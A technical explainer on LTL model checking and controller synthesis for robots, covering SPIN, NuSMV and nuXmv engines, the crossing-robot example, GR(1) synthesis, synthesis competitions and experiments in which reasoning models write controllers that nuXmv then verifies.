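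Some of SPIN's memory-saving options can make it miss violations. Bitstate search stores only a few hash bits per state, so it can treat a new state as already visited and miss a violation. Debian's *V6.Updates*, a copy of the developers' change log, explains that the parallel breadth-first search looks only for cycles of up to ten steps by default. It could therefore miss a violation in a patrol with longer rounds.

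### Symbolic engines in NuSMV and nuXmv

NuSMV and nuXmv describe whole sets of states by Boolean formulas and never list them individually. They offer several engines.

Binary decision diagrams (BDDs) store a Boolean function as a graph in which identical parts appear only once. The checker computes the successors of a whole set of states in one operation, and the time and memory this takes depend on the size of the diagram, which can be tiny even for a huge set. However, a bad variable order can make the diagram huge even for a simple set. For example, on a map of 1,024 cells, with ten bits for each robot's position, the diagram for the condition "both robots are in the same cell" has 32 nodes if the bits of the two positions alternate, but 3,071 if all the bits of one robot come first.

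Bounded model checking encodes the search for a violating lasso within k steps of the model as one large Boolean formula, then uses a SAT solver to look for values that make the formula true. It is good at finding short counterexamples, but if it finds none, longer ones may still exist. A shortest violating lasso never has more states than the product, so searching up to that bound would give a proof, but for models of interesting size the bound is too large to be practical.

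IC3 also uses a SAT solver but does not write out long runs. For a safety requirement, it keeps a series of sets of states. The first contains at least the states reachable within one step, the second at least those reachable within two, and so on. When a set contains a state that leads to a violation, IC3 tries to show that the previous set cannot reach that state in one step. If it succeeds, it removes the state and as many similar ones as it can. Once two neighboring sets are equal, no run can leave them, and the requirement is proved. One approach to liveness is to prove that no run visits an accepting state more than some fixed number of times, which rules out an accepting cycle.

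| Engine | Available in | Favorable cases | Meaning of "no counterexample" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit search | SPIN | Many processes that rarely interact | Proof, if the search stores full states and finishes |
| Decision diagrams | NuSMV, nuXmv | Many combinations with a regular structure | Proof |
| Bounded model checking | NuSMV, nuXmv | Finding a short violation | None within the bound |
| IC3 | nuXmv | Proofs on models too large for decision diagrams | Proof |

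None of these engines computes probabilities, which is the work of PRISM and Storm.

### Versions and licenses

License terms may decide which tool a company uses. SPIN has had a permissive BSD license since 2016. The Linux distribution Debian packages version 6.5.2, but development has nearly stopped, with only one code change in the twelve months to June 2026 according to Open Hub's *spin checker* entry.

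Fondazione Bruno Kessler (FBK), a research institute in Trento, maintains the other two, NuSMV and nuXmv. The latest version listed on FBK's *NuSMV* page is 2.7.1, dated September 25, 2025. NuSMV is open source under the LGPL, which permits commercial use. However, in its 2024 announcement *Version 2.7.0*, FBK asks users to consider switching to nuXmv, which adds stronger SAT-based engines and can handle models with unbounded integers and real numbers. Several other verification tools use nuXmv as a back end. According to FBK's *The nuXmv model checker*, it is available only as a compiled program for non-commercial or academic use. Version 2.2.0 of nuXmv added an interface for C programs and, according to FBK's *New API and bug fixes*, another algorithm, rlive, for checking LTL on finite models.

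### A drone, five tools and twenty minutes

Robotics researchers have used these programs for many years. *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues, 2019) lists case studies that include a home-care robot, pilotless aircraft and a humanoid's communication software. Dinh and Holvoet's *Verifying autonomous decision making against environment assumptions* is especially useful because few studies run several tools on the same problem.

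Dinh and Holvoet studied a drone that inspects electricity pylons. Its decision rule uses 16 variables, such as battery level and the state of the radio link, to choose among 17 actions. The variables can take 221,184 combinations of values. Dinh and Holvoet compressed the rule into one Boolean formula per action and gave it to ProB, SPIN, TLC, Alloy and NuSMV, allowing 20 minutes per property on a desktop computer with 32 gigabytes of memory.

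| Property of the full rule | Alloy | NuSMV | ProB, SPIN, TLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lands only at a landing zone | 1.0 s | 0.58 s | not verified |
| Never flies without permission | 1.3 s | 0.02 s | not verified |
| Notifies the operator of faults | 2.0 s | 0.02 s | not verified |
| Eventually completes the inspection | 4.0 s | 0.58 s | not verified |

Only NuSMV proved the properties, because Alloy's results cover only runs of up to 50 steps. Dinh and Holvoet attribute the failures to explicit search. The model has a modest number of states for SPIN, but it initially lets every variable change to any value at each step. Any of the 221,184 combinations of values can then follow any other, which gives about 49 billion transitions. An explicit search has to try them one by one, whereas a symbolic model needs no formula for an unconstrained variable.

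That can't be the full explanation, because SPIN still failed to verify two of the three properties on a reduced rule with only 64 combinations. The translation of the formula is a likelier cause there, since Dinh and Holvoet joined all the assumptions and the property into one long implication. A separate translator such as Spot might have changed the result.

Their way of finding assumptions is worth copying. They first checked each property with no assumptions, read the counterexample, added an assumption that ruled it out, and repeated this until the property held. The final list includes "the communication link never gets lost" and "if the UAV keeps executing the action take off, eventually it will be flying". An operator can use such a list to see when the proof applies. The assumptions should also be satisfiable together, since contradictory assumptions make every property hold.

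### Behavior trees and driving

Many robots use a behavior tree, a diagram of checks and actions that the robot's program re-evaluates from the top at every clock tick. *BehaVerify* (Serbinowska, Wooding et al., 2026) translates such trees into nuXmv models. A direct translation makes each visit to a node one step. BehaVerify makes a whole tick one step and keeps the intermediate values as definitions, which add no states. In a small drone example, two ticks take 15 steps in the direct translation and two in the compressed one. The drone and its goal move on a 20-by-20 grid, and the model, including the tree's own variables, has at most 1.6 million states.

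Serbinowska and colleagues compared BehaVerify with another checker on trees of up to 2,055 nodes. They also rebuilt a drone controller with more than 30 nodes, taken from work on a third tool, and found that it could violate its battery-priority rule, which nobody had reported.

Driving requires much faster answers. *Real-Time Model Checking for Closed-Loop Robot Reactive Planning* (Chandler, Porr and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier experiment that connected SPIN to a simulated car to plan overtaking. Verification took about 20 milliseconds, but compiling the model and exchanging messages brought the delay to roughly three seconds. Chandler and colleagues therefore wrote a small checker directly into the code of a low-powered robot and tested it against a 100-millisecond deadline.

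Their robot builds a 15-state model from its laser scanner whenever it meets an obstacle. It then checks

¬(safe U (safe ∧ horizon)),

where "horizon" means that the road ahead looks clear. The formula states that no safe route to a clear road exists, so a counterexample is a route, and the robot drives it. In tests with a cul-de-sac, this improved on a robot that reacted one step at a time. The plan is safe only if the obstacles stay still and the errors in steering and scanning stay within set limits. Chandler (2025), in *Model Checking for Trustworthy Reasoning in Autonomous Driving*, extends the method to robots that also have a destination.

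*Hybrid Spatiotemporal Logic for Automotive Applications* (2026) covers five driving scenarios, four on highways and one at an intersection. Its logic can also describe the relative positions of vehicles, which plain LTL can do only with a separate proposition for each arrangement. The checker generates runs on a grid up to a maximum length, so, like bounded model checking, it does not check longer runs.

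### The 2026 Model Checking Contest

The largest recent comparison of LTL model checkers, the Model Checking Contest, used Petri nets, not robot models. Three programs entered its LTL category. TAPAAL, from Aalborg University, produced the 58,135 answers mentioned earlier, including 2,755 that no other program found. Kordon and colleagues also publish a reliability comparison, which covers somewhat fewer answers:

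| Program | LTL answers compared | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| TAPAAL | 55,343 | 55,343 |
| ITS-Tools (Sorbonne Université) | 55,318 | 55,318 |
| TY (Ferrite Technology) | 5,969 | 5,964 |

TY was a newcomer that its developer wrote with generative AI. SPIN, NuSMV and nuXmv did not take part, so the contest results do not show how they compare with TAPAAL. The contest is still relevant to some robot problems, because a fleet on a map is naturally modeled as a Petri net, with a place for each cell and a token for each robot. An engineer with such a model could try TAPAAL or ITS-Tools on it directly.

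### State explosion

As with the robots in separate corridors, k robots that move independently on a map of n cells have nᵏ joint positions. If each robot can stay in place or move in one of four directions, each joint position has up to 5ᵏ joint moves. The following table is for a map of 100 cells and assumes a compact 16 bytes per stored state.

| Robots | Joint positions | Memory | Joint moves per position, up to |
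|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1.6 kB | 5 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 160 kB | 25 |
| 3 | 1 million | 16 MB | 125 |
| 4 | 100 million | 1.6 GB | 625 |
| 5 | 10 billion | 160 GB | 3,125 |
| 6 | 1 trillion | 16 TB | 15,625 |

A laptop can store every combination of positions for four robots but not for five. Everything else in the model multiplies the number of combinations. Ten doors that may each be open or closed multiply it by 1,024, and an automaton with four states multiplies it by up to four.

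If the robots are identical and the requirement doesn't distinguish between them, the checker only needs to track how many robots are in each cell. Five robots then have about 92 million arrangements instead of 10 billion.

Splitting the problem into smaller checks reduces the work even more. To show that no two of ten robots ever collide, an engineer can check the 45 pairs separately, each with 10,000 combinations of positions. This is sound if the model of each pair allows everything the two robots might do in the full team, including stopping for a third. Checking pairs does not work for liveness, because three robots can each wait for the next in a circle and block one another forever, even if any two of them alone would get through.

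### From the model to the code

The proof for the waiting robot applies only to a model of about twenty lines. The deployed robot runs different code, its camera may miss a person, and its wheels may slip. The checker cannot examine anything the modeller left out. *Using SPIN*, a manual for the program, describes a model as an abstraction that contains only selected aspects of a design.

Discrete models often leave out timing. BehaVerify's models assume that actions return immediately and that the surroundings do not change during a tick. If a tick takes 50 milliseconds on the robot, a person can step into the crossing after the program reads the sensor but before the wheels turn.

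Logs from the real robot can expose such gaps. Suppose the robot enters the free crossing, a wheel slips, and a person arrives while the robot is still there. The log contains the steps {c}, {h, c}. The engineer can ask the model checker whether the model ever does the same, by checking that it never does:

`LTLSPEC G !(c & !h & X (h & c))`

This formula holds for the waiting controller. In the model, the robot always leaves c at the next step, but the real robot has slipped and stayed in c, so the safety proof no longer applies to it. If the engineer adds slipping to the model, the checker reports a violation of G(h → ¬c).

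An engineer can check a counterexample by trying to reproduce it in a simulator that runs the real code. If the simulator reproduces it, the fault is probably real; if not, the model may allow behavior the robot can't produce. The engineer can also plant a fault, such as deleting the line that makes the robot wait, which should make the safety requirement fail. If the requirement still holds, the formula or the model is wrong, perhaps because nothing ever makes h true.

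Another approach removes the hand translation between model and code. BehaVerify generates Python or Haskell code from the same file as the nuXmv model, and the Python version can run on robots through ROS, a widely used robot software framework. The tool in *A formal implementation of Behavior Trees to act in robotics* (2025) goes further and executes the formal model itself on the robot. Both methods still require the translator to be correct.

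SPIN can also verify C code directly through a companion tool called Modex, according to the program's repository, nimble-code's *Spin*. Zaks and Joshi (2008), in *Verifying Multi-threaded C Programs with SPIN*, compiled C programs to bytecode and used SPIN to control the virtual machine that ran them. Checking the code itself catches programming errors that would not appear in a hand-written model, but real code has many more variables and therefore many more states. The value of h still has to come from a model of the people at the crossing.

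## Synthesizing a controller from full LTL

A person wrote the waiting controller for the crossing, and the model checker tested it. A reactive synthesis tool instead constructs the controller from the formula. Strix, SemML and ltlsynt, which is part of Spot, accept any LTL formula and stand out in the annual competition. All three translate the formula into a deterministic parity automaton, treat the automaton as a game between the robot and its environment, and turn a winning strategy for the robot into a controller.

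### Writing the specification

The tool has to know which propositions the robot controls. In the crossing example, h is an input, which the environment controls, and a, b and c are outputs. The tool receives no separate model of the corridor, so the formula must include the movement rules:

```
MOVES='G(a|b|c) & G!(a&b) & G!(a&c) & G!(b&c) & !b & G(a -> X!b) & G(b -> X!a)'
SAFE='G(h -> !c)'
PATROL='G F a & G F b'
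FREE='G F !h'
ltlsynt --ins=h --outs=a,b,c -f "$MOVES & $SAFE & $PATROL"
ltlsynt --ins=h --outs=a,b,c -f "$MOVES & $SAFE & ($FREE -> $PATROL)"
```

The first specification is unrealizable. The second adds the assumption that the crossing is free infinitely often, so the tool reports it as realizable and prints a controller. According to Spot's *LTLSYNT* manual page, the exit status is 0 for a realizable input and 1 for an unrealizable one, so a script can act on the result.

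Without the movement rules in MOVES, synthesis can produce a controller that satisfies the original requirement but is useless. For example, the controller can keep a and b true and c false at every step, which would require the robot to be in two places at once.

The position of the assumption matters too. In the second command, it applies only to the patrol, so the robot must obey the movement and safety rules whether or not the person ever leaves. Moving those rules inside the implication would change nothing here, because the person could still leave after any finite history, and a robot that had broken a rule could then lose. An assumption that can fail at a definite step is more dangerous. Suppose the engineer assumes that nobody stays in the crossing for more than three steps, and makes every rule depend on this. If somebody stays for a fourth step, the implication is true whatever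 happens next, and the controller may drive the robot into the crossing.

Running the same command with X h in place of h in SAFE confirms that the robot must see the crossing before it moves. The specification becomes unrealizable even with the assumption, so a robot with a slow sensor would need a stronger assumption about how people behave around it.

Larger specifications usually come in the Temporal Logic Synthesis Format (TLSF), which the competition uses. Here is the crossing in TLSF:

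```
INFO {
  TITLE:       "Crossing"
  DESCRIPTION: "Patrol a and b, keep out of c while a person is there"
  SEMANTICS:   Mealy
  TARGET:      Mealy
}
MAIN {
  INPUTS    { h; }
  OUTPUTS   { a; b; c; }
  PRESET    { !b; }
  ASSUME    { G F !h; }
  ASSERT    { a || b || c; !(a && b); !(a && c); !(b && c);
              a -> X !b; b -> X !a; h -> !c; }
  GUARANTEE { G F a; G F b; }
}
```

"Mealy" means that the environment moves first in each step. Every line under ASSERT has an implicit G. TLSF combines the sections into PRESET ∧ (ASSUME → (G ASSERT ∧ GUARANTEE)), so the controller has to keep the safety rule only if the assumption holds. A "strict" variant lists step-by-step assumptions separately, under REQUIRE. The controller must then keep the ASSERT rules until the environment breaks a REQUIRE rule, after which it may break them. A safety rule that must hold unconditionally is therefore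 easier to write as a plain formula.

TLSF also allows parameters, so one file can describe a family of specifications, such as those for a controller with n clients. The command `ltlsynt --tlsf=crossing.tlsf` reads the file using a separate converter called syfco.

### Solving the game

In each round of the game, the environment chooses h and then the robot chooses a cell. The automaton's state only needs to record the robot's cell and the end the robot must reach next. This gives four states, plus a losing state for any run that breaks a rule. The table lists the legal moves, with those that reach the required end in bold.

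| Robot's cell and next end | Moves if h is true | Moves if h is false |
|---|---|---|
| In a, next b | a | a, c |
| In c, next b | a, **b** | a, **b**, c |
| In b, next a | b | b, c |
| In c, next a | **a**, b | **a**, b, c |

The automaton gives each move a number, and the robot wins if the highest number that occurs infinitely often is even. A bold move gets 2. Without the assumption, every other move gets 1, so the robot has to make bold moves infinitely often to win.

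A game solver works backward from the good moves. From either state in c, the robot can make a bold move whatever the environment does. From a, the robot can enter c only if h is false, so the environment wins from the starting state by always making h true. According to Křetínský and colleagues, SemML 2.0 can output such an environment strategy for any unrealizable formula it solves.

The assumption changes the numbers on the other moves to 1 if the crossing is free and 0 if it is occupied. If the environment keeps the robot out forever, only 0 recurs, and the robot wins because the assumption has failed. If the crossing is free infinitely often but the robot stops making progress, 1 recurs and the robot loses. The robot can avoid this by entering c whenever the crossing is free and then continuing to the far end.

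A player who can win a parity game can do so without remembering earlier moves, as Jacobs, Pérez and colleagues (2024) note of the competition's games in *The Reactive Synthesis Competition (SYNTCOMP)*. A winning strategy therefore needs only one choice for each automaton state and input.

### From a strategy to a controller

The strategy becomes a Mealy machine, a finite-state machine whose output depends on its current state and input:

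| State | Output if h is true | Output if h is false | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| At a | a | c | At a if h, otherwise Toward b |
| Toward b | b | b | At b |
| At b | b | c | At b if h, otherwise Toward a |
| Toward a | a | a | At a |

This is the same waiting controller as before, and no machine with fewer states can satisfy the specification. If the crossing is always free, the machine eventually repeats a cycle of states, each with one output. The cycle must include a visit to a, a visit to b and a crossing in each direction, so it has at least four states.

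The specification also allows slower controllers, such as one that waits for a hundred free steps before each crossing. LTL does not rank them, and a synthesis tool may return any controller that wins.

A circuit needs two bits of memory to store the four states. Here is one in Verilog, a common hardware description language, where p means "heading for a" and q means "now in c":

```
module solution(input clk, input h, output a, output b, output c);
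  reg p = 0, q = 0;
  assign c = ~h & ~q;
  assign b = ~c & (p ^ q);
  assign a = ~c & ~(p ^ q);
  always @(posedge clk) begin
    p <= p ^ q;
    q <= c;
  end
endmodule
```

The competition requires circuits in AIGER, a format that has only AND gates, inverters and memory bits. This controller uses six AND gates and two memory bits. In ltlsynt, the `--aiger` option produces a circuit, and `--verify` checks that circuit against the formula.

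For bigger machines, the assignment of bit patterns to states can change the size of the circuit by orders of magnitude. SemML 2.0 builds up to four versions of the circuit, with and without first reducing the machine and with two ways of numbering the states, and returns the smallest. If several moves win from the same state, the tool keeps them all while it searches for states to merge, because it can merge two states only if they have a winning move in common.

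### Building only part of the automaton

*SemML* (Křetínský, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2025) reports that the usual bottleneck is constructing the automaton rather than solving the game, and that much of this construction can be unnecessary. For the formula ¬a ∨ GF(a ∧ X b), a system that controls a can win by making a false at the first step, so the tool doesn't need to build the states that track the recurring task.

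Strix and SemML therefore alternate between building states with Owl's labeled automata and trying to solve the game on the states built so far. They differ in how they choose which state to build next.

Strix keeps the unexplored states in one queue, sorted roughly by "trueness", the share of truth assignments that satisfy a state's formula if every temporal part is treated as an ordinary proposition. States that look good for the system are at one end of the queue, and states that look good for the environment are at the other. The measure is crude, since it gives almost no information about a formula such as X X φ. Strix can also leave a needed successor of an important state unexplored because other states in the queue have more extreme scores.

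SemML decides locally, at each state, which moves to explore. When it tries to prove that the system wins, it follows every move of the environment but only one move of the system from each state. A machine-learning model ranks the system's moves using features of the formulas on the labels. Once SemML has explored these moves from every state it reaches, the solver checks whether the system already wins. If not, SemML returns to some of the states, adds the next move in the ranking and tries again. It periodically tries to prove instead that the environment wins.

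Suppose the learned model wrongly recommends staying in a even when the crossing is free. SemML first builds a game in which the robot never leaves a. The solver finds that the robot does not win this game, but it cannot yet declare the specification unrealizable because SemML has not explored the move to c. SemML then adds that move and eventually finds the controller.

Even an inaccurate learned model cannot cause a wrong answer, because the solver treats unexplored states as lost for whichever player it is trying to prove the winner. A player who wins under that assumption also wins the full game. In the worst case, SemML builds the whole automaton and wastes the time spent on the learned model's advice. The guarantee depends on the automaton construction and the solver, and bugs in their code remain possible, which is a good reason to model-check the result.

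The advice must also be quick to compute, as the tool needs hundreds of recommendations per second. Version 2.0 first scores all moves individually, then compares only the eight best in pairs. Křetínský and colleagues trained the model on artificial formulas, so its training data did not include the competition benchmarks.

ltlsynt normally builds the whole automaton, but tries to simplify the problem first. It splits a specification into parts that share no outputs and solves them separately. It also looks for strategies that are obvious from the formula. One benchmark family asks each output to copy a neighboring input, G(eᵢ ↔ sᵢ₊₁). ltlsynt recognizes the pattern and answers in under a second, while SemML and Strix time out on the large automaton.

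### SemML 2.0 against Strix and ltlsynt

SYNTCOMP began in 2014 and has separate tracks for deciding realizability and for producing a circuit. Jacobs and colleagues describe a time limit of one hour per problem. The organizers model-check the circuits and accept the few that are too large to check.

In April 2026, Křetínský and colleagues ran SemML 2.0 and its rivals on 1,585 benchmarks from the 2025 competition, with a limit of 30 minutes for each:

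| Tool | Realizability decided | Mealy machines | Circuits | Circuit quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemML 2.0 | 1,412 | 1,391 | 1,375 | 1.82 |
| SemML 1.0 | 1,361 | not supported | 1,273 | 1.38 |
| Strix | 1,346 | 1,314 | 1,330 | 1.85 |
| ltlsynt | 1,319 | 1,204 | 1,213 | 1.28 |

The quality score gives 2 points to a circuit that matches the smallest one found and 1 point to a circuit about ten times larger. It covers only the problems each tool solved, so leaving hard problems unsolved does not lower a tool's score.

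The differences in the totals look small because most benchmarks do not distinguish between the tools. Every tool solved 924 of them quickly, and none solved another 128. SemML's lead of 66 over Strix in realizability is substantial relative to the remaining 533.

SemML is a poor choice for a specification as small as the crossing because it takes several seconds to start, mostly to load Java and the learned models. It was about 11 times slower than ltlsynt on average over all the circuit problems, but almost four times faster on problems where at least one of the two tools needed more than 30 seconds.

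The tools also fail on different problems. SemML 2.0 decided 136 specifications that ltlsynt did not, and ltlsynt decided 43 that SemML did not. Many of those 43 were for arbiters, which share a resource among several clients. Synthesizing an arbiter requires nearly the whole automaton, so partial exploration only adds work. An engineer with a difficult specification therefore has good reason to try both tools.

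SemML's developers ran this comparison themselves, but in the 2025 competition ltlsynt produced 1,297 solutions and SemML 1,295. According to Křetínský and colleagues, new benchmarks had triggered a crash in SemML that was trivial to fix. The workshop SYNT (2026) scheduled the announcement of the 2026 competition results for July 25, 2026, after the evaluation of SemML 2.0.

### Controllers written by reasoning models

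*Natural Synthesis*, the May 2026 experiment in guessing controllers and checking them, uses a reasoning model instead of a game. The model, a language model that writes out intermediate reasoning before it answers, receives a TLSF specification without its title or comments and writes a Verilog module much like the one above. If it classifies the specification as unrealizable, it writes a module for the environment instead. Other software converts the module into a circuit, which nuXmv checks with IC3. A failed check produces a counterexample, which goes back to the model with a request for a repair.

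| Counterexamples returned | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,193 | 1,392 |
| Up to one | 1,311 | 1,449 |
| Up to two | 1,355 | 1,467 |

Of the 1,586 problems, GPT-5.5 solved 1,392 on its first attempts, compared with 1,297 for ltlsynt. Those 1,392 included 640 realizable and 752 unrealizable specifications. The counterexamples then helped GPT-5.5 solve 75 more.

The guarantee comes entirely from the check, so if nuXmv proves that the module satisfies the specification, it does not matter how the module was produced. An environment module that passes its check shows with the same certainty that no controller exists. The proof also relies on the programs that convert the Verilog and the TLSF into nuXmv's language.

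Failure to solve a problem, however, doesn't show whether a controller exists. The language model may have missed one, or nuXmv may have reached its limit of ten minutes or 32 gigabytes of memory. SemML and ltlsynt use a complete method, so with enough time and memory they can determine whether a controller exists for every specification.

GPT-5.5's 1,467 and SemML 2.0's 1,375 aren't directly comparable because the test conditions were too different. For example, ltlsynt solved 1,297 problems in the competition, where it had an hour and 160 gigabytes for each, but 1,213 in the 30-minute test on another machine. The language models had no comparable limit. *Natural Synthesis* also compares them with the 2025 version of SemML, the one that crashed. However, it counts only solutions that passed the check, while the competition also counts circuits that were too large to check.

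The amount of reasoning had a large effect on GPT-5.5's first attempts. The table measures reasoning in tokens, the word fragments a language model produces.

| Reasoning setting | Average reasoning tokens | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 123 |
| Low | 1,025 | 911 |
| Medium | 3,450 | 1,287 |
| High | 5,343 | 1,378 |
| Highest | 6,892 | 1,392 |

The last increase, of about 1,500 tokens per problem, added only 14 solutions, while returning a single counterexample added 57. Past a certain point, an engineer with a fixed token budget should therefore use the rest on repairs.

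An earlier study reached a less favorable conclusion. In *Can LLMs Perform Synthesis?*, Egolf, Zhou and Tripakis (2026) gave GPT-5 one attempt at each of 433 realizable competition problems, with medium reasoning and a cap on output length. GPT-5 solved 229 (53%), while ltlsynt solved 396 within ten minutes each. *Natural Synthesis* incorrectly lists the GPT-5 result as 229 out of 1,586, which would be 14%.

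*Natural Synthesis* attributes the contrast to the unrealizable problems, the use of Verilog, the counterexamples and the larger reasoning budgets. Counterexamples and budget can't explain all of it, since GPT-5.5 solved 81% of its problems on the first attempt at the medium setting. The output language probably matters. Egolf and colleagues found that GPT-5 solved 229 problems when it wrote in nuXmv's input language but only 150 in AIGER, where 145 answers had syntax errors. The newer model presumably also helped. OpenAI and Google have since released stronger models, so the totals in both studies probably understate what language models can now do.

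A model that gets stuck has no infinite runs, so it can satisfy every LTL formula without doing anything. Egolf and colleagues ran nuXmv with an option that rejects such models and separately confirmed that each accepted controller was deterministic.

Language models can also attempt to produce a single design that works for any number of clients, a problem that has no general algorithm. A robotics version would be one traffic controller for any number of robots. *Natural Synthesis* includes 57 such specifications. Both language models solved about 35 on average on the first attempt, and counterexamples raised Gemini's average to 38. "Solved" has a weaker meaning here, because nuXmv can check only one number of clients at a time, and *Natural Synthesis* tested each design only up to the largest number in the competition. A design that passes for every number up to 27 might still fail for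 28. An engineer who knows the size of the fleet can check the design at that size and get the full guarantee.

In the final experiment, Gemini translated 57 plain-English descriptions into TLSF and wrote a module for each. On average over three runs, 33.7 modules passed the check against Gemini's own translation, but only 25.7 of those also passed against the formula a person had written. The other eight were proved correct against a specification that may not have been the intended one.

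### From competition benchmarks to robots

SYNTCOMP's organizers collect problems from participants' research and the literature, and generate larger versions of existing ones. Many of the problems describe hardware components or arbiters, and one family encodes an endless game of tic-tac-toe. Most are short. In the 2021 collection, the median problem had four inputs, three outputs and a formula of 896 characters.

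A robot's map has a different structure. The corridor needed seven movement rules for three cells. On a map of 100 cells, seven outputs are enough to number the cells. But the automaton needs at least 100 states to enforce the movement rules alone, because the legal next cells depend on the current one. More robots, patrol goals and pending requests multiply that number. The competition totals do not show how the tools perform on formulas that mostly describe a map.

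The engineer can instead keep the map out of the formula by building an automaton for the mission alone, combining it with the map in a separate program, and giving ltlsynt the finished game with `--from-pgame`. Another option is to restrict the mission to GR(1), for which solving the game takes time polynomial in the number of states.

The competition also scores circuits by their number of gates, which matters little on a robot's computer. An operator cares more about distance, battery use and waiting time, none of which LTL measures. The controller that waits for a hundred free steps before each crossing would patrol very poorly, but it would lose few points because its counter needs few gates.

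Finally, the benchmarks come with their assumptions already written. For a robot, choosing them is a large part of the work.

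## Synthesizing robot missions from restricted forms of LTL

Synthesis from full LTL can require a very large deterministic automaton, and a robot's movement rules make it larger still. Most robotics tools therefore accept only a restricted form of LTL called GR(1) (generalized reactivity of rank 1). In GR(1), the engineer directly writes the rules of a game between the robot and its environment, so the tool can solve the game without first building an automaton. For tasks that end, engineers usually choose LTLf.

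### The GR(1) form

A GR(1) specification has three kinds of statement for the environment and the same three for the robot. Here they are for the crossing:

| | Environment (assumptions) | Robot (guarantees) |
|---|---|---|
| Initial condition | none | ¬b |
| Rules for every step | none | a → X ¬b, b → X ¬a, h → ¬c |
| Recurring goals | GF ¬h | GF a, GF b |

A step rule can mention the current step and the next one, but nothing later. A recurring goal is GF followed by a condition on a single step. If p₁, …, pₘ are the environment's recurring conditions and q₁, …, qₙ the robot's, the robot has to satisfy

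(GF p₁ ∧ … ∧ GF pₘ) → (GF q₁ ∧ … ∧ GF qₙ).

The step rules stay outside this implication, as in the strict variant of TLSF, so the robot must follow them until the environment breaks one of its own step rules. Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues call this strict realizability in *Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs* (2011). They give an example in which a system could otherwise win by breaking its own step rule to prevent an assumption from holding. Under the strict reading, the specification is unrealizable, so the engineer learns about the problem.

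This is the crossing in the language of Spectra, a GR(1) tool from Tel Aviv University:

```
spec Crossing

env boolean h;
sys {A, C, B} pos;

asm GF !h;

gar ini pos != B;
gar trans pos = A -> next(pos) != B;
gar trans pos = B -> next(pos) != A;
gar G (h -> pos != C);
gar GF pos = A;
gar GF pos = B;
```

Spectra distinguishes `G` from `trans` because many other GR(1) tools give "always" a slightly different meaning from LTL's. They apply a rule about the current step only when a player leaves that step, so a robot can enter a forbidden state from which the environment has no legal move. In those tools, it is safer to write the rule about the next step, as X h → X ¬c, and add ¬(h ∧ c) as an initial condition.

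### Computing the winning states

The algorithm uses one basic operation. Pre(S) is the set of states from which the robot can make sure that the next state is in S, whatever the environment does. The winning states are

W = νZ. ⋀ⱼ μY. ⋁ᵢ νX. (qⱼ ∧ Pre(Z)) ∨ Pre(Y) ∨ (¬pᵢ ∧ Pre(X)).

The symbol μ means "start with the empty set and add states until nothing changes", and ν means "start with all states and remove some until nothing changes". According to *Fully Generalized Reactivity(1) Synthesis* (2024), the three parts in brackets correspond to three ways for the robot to play. It can reach its current goal qⱼ and stay among the winning states, move closer to the goal, or wait, possibly forever, for assumption pᵢ to come true.

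In the crossing, a state is a cell together with the value of h. For the goal b, the loop over Y adds states in three rounds:

| Round | States added | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | In b, crossing free or occupied | The robot has reached the goal |
| 2 | In c, crossing free | It can move to b whatever h does next |
| 2 | In a, crossing occupied | It can wait, then enter c as soon as h is false |
| 3 | In a, crossing free | The next step leads to one of the states from round 2 |

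The state "in a, crossing free" is added only in round 3 because the assumption already holds there. A robot that stayed in a through infinitely many steps with the crossing free would fail its patrol even though the environment satisfied the assumption.

The computation for goal a is symmetric and gives the same five states. The second pass of the outer loop removes none of them, so they are the winning states. The sixth combination, with the robot and a person both in c, breaks the safety rule. Without the assumption, the winning set is empty.

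The controller needs to store only its current goal. It moves to a state from an earlier round when it can, waits when it cannot, and switches goals when it reaches the current one. In the crossing example, this produces the same waiting controller as before.

Bloem and colleagues prove that the algorithm needs on the order of n·m·N² computations of Pre, for n robot goals, m recurring assumptions and N states. Plain nested loops take cubic time in N, but restarting each inner loop from an earlier result reduces this to quadratic. *Performance Heuristics for GR(1) Synthesis and Related Algorithms* (2017) reports no known GR(1) tool that had implemented this shortcut, though Spectra now does. The shortcut requires keeping earlier results in memory as BDDs, the diagrams these tools use to store sets of states. *Decomposing GR(1) Games with Singleton Liveness Guarantees for Efficient Synthesis*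 (2017) points out that keeping many BDDs in memory slows the reordering of their variables.

The bound is polynomial in the number of states, but each new proposition can double that number and so quadruple the bound. Ten new propositions can multiply the bound by about a million.

### Requirements that need an encoding

GR(1) has no U operator, no plain F and no nesting beyond GF. Many common requirements still fit if the engineer adds a bit of memory as an extra output and writes step rules that update it:

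| Requirement | Extra bit | What to add |
|---|---|---|
| Go to b after every call | "pending": a call sets it, reaching b clears it | GF ¬pending |
| Visit a at least once | "visited": reaching a sets it for good | GF visited |
| Do not visit b before a | the same bit | b → visited |
| Keep out of c from an alarm until the all-clear | "active": the alarm sets it, the all-clear clears it | active → ¬c |
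| If p holds now and q at the next step, r must hold at the step after | "previous p": stores the last value of p | (previous p ∧ q) → X r |

If a call arrives while the robot is in b, "pending" should stay false, because F b includes the present step. Bloem and colleagues show that bits like this one can track any condition on the past. More generally, GR(1) can handle any assumption or guarantee that has a deterministic Büchi automaton, using the automaton's state as memory. Most of Dwyer's specification patterns have such an automaton, and Spectra includes those patterns as a library.

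The formula FG b, "reach b and stay there", has no such automaton. The usual substitute is a bit that the robot must eventually set. Once set, the bit stays set and the robot must remain in b. This works if the robot controls whether it stays in b. It fails for a condition that depends on people, such as "the corridor is eventually quiet for good", because the robot cannot determine when it is safe to set the bit.

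GR(1) also cannot express conditional recurrence. An engineer might want to assume GF try → GF open, meaning that if the robot tries a door infinitely often, the door opens infinitely often. GR(1) allows the stronger assumption GF open and the weaker assumption GF(¬try ∨ open), which helps only a robot that keeps trying at every step.

### Tasks that end

A delivery robot has to finish. Suppose it starts in a, must fetch something from b and return, and must keep out of the crossing while a person is there:

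F(b ∧ F a) ∧ G(h → ¬c).

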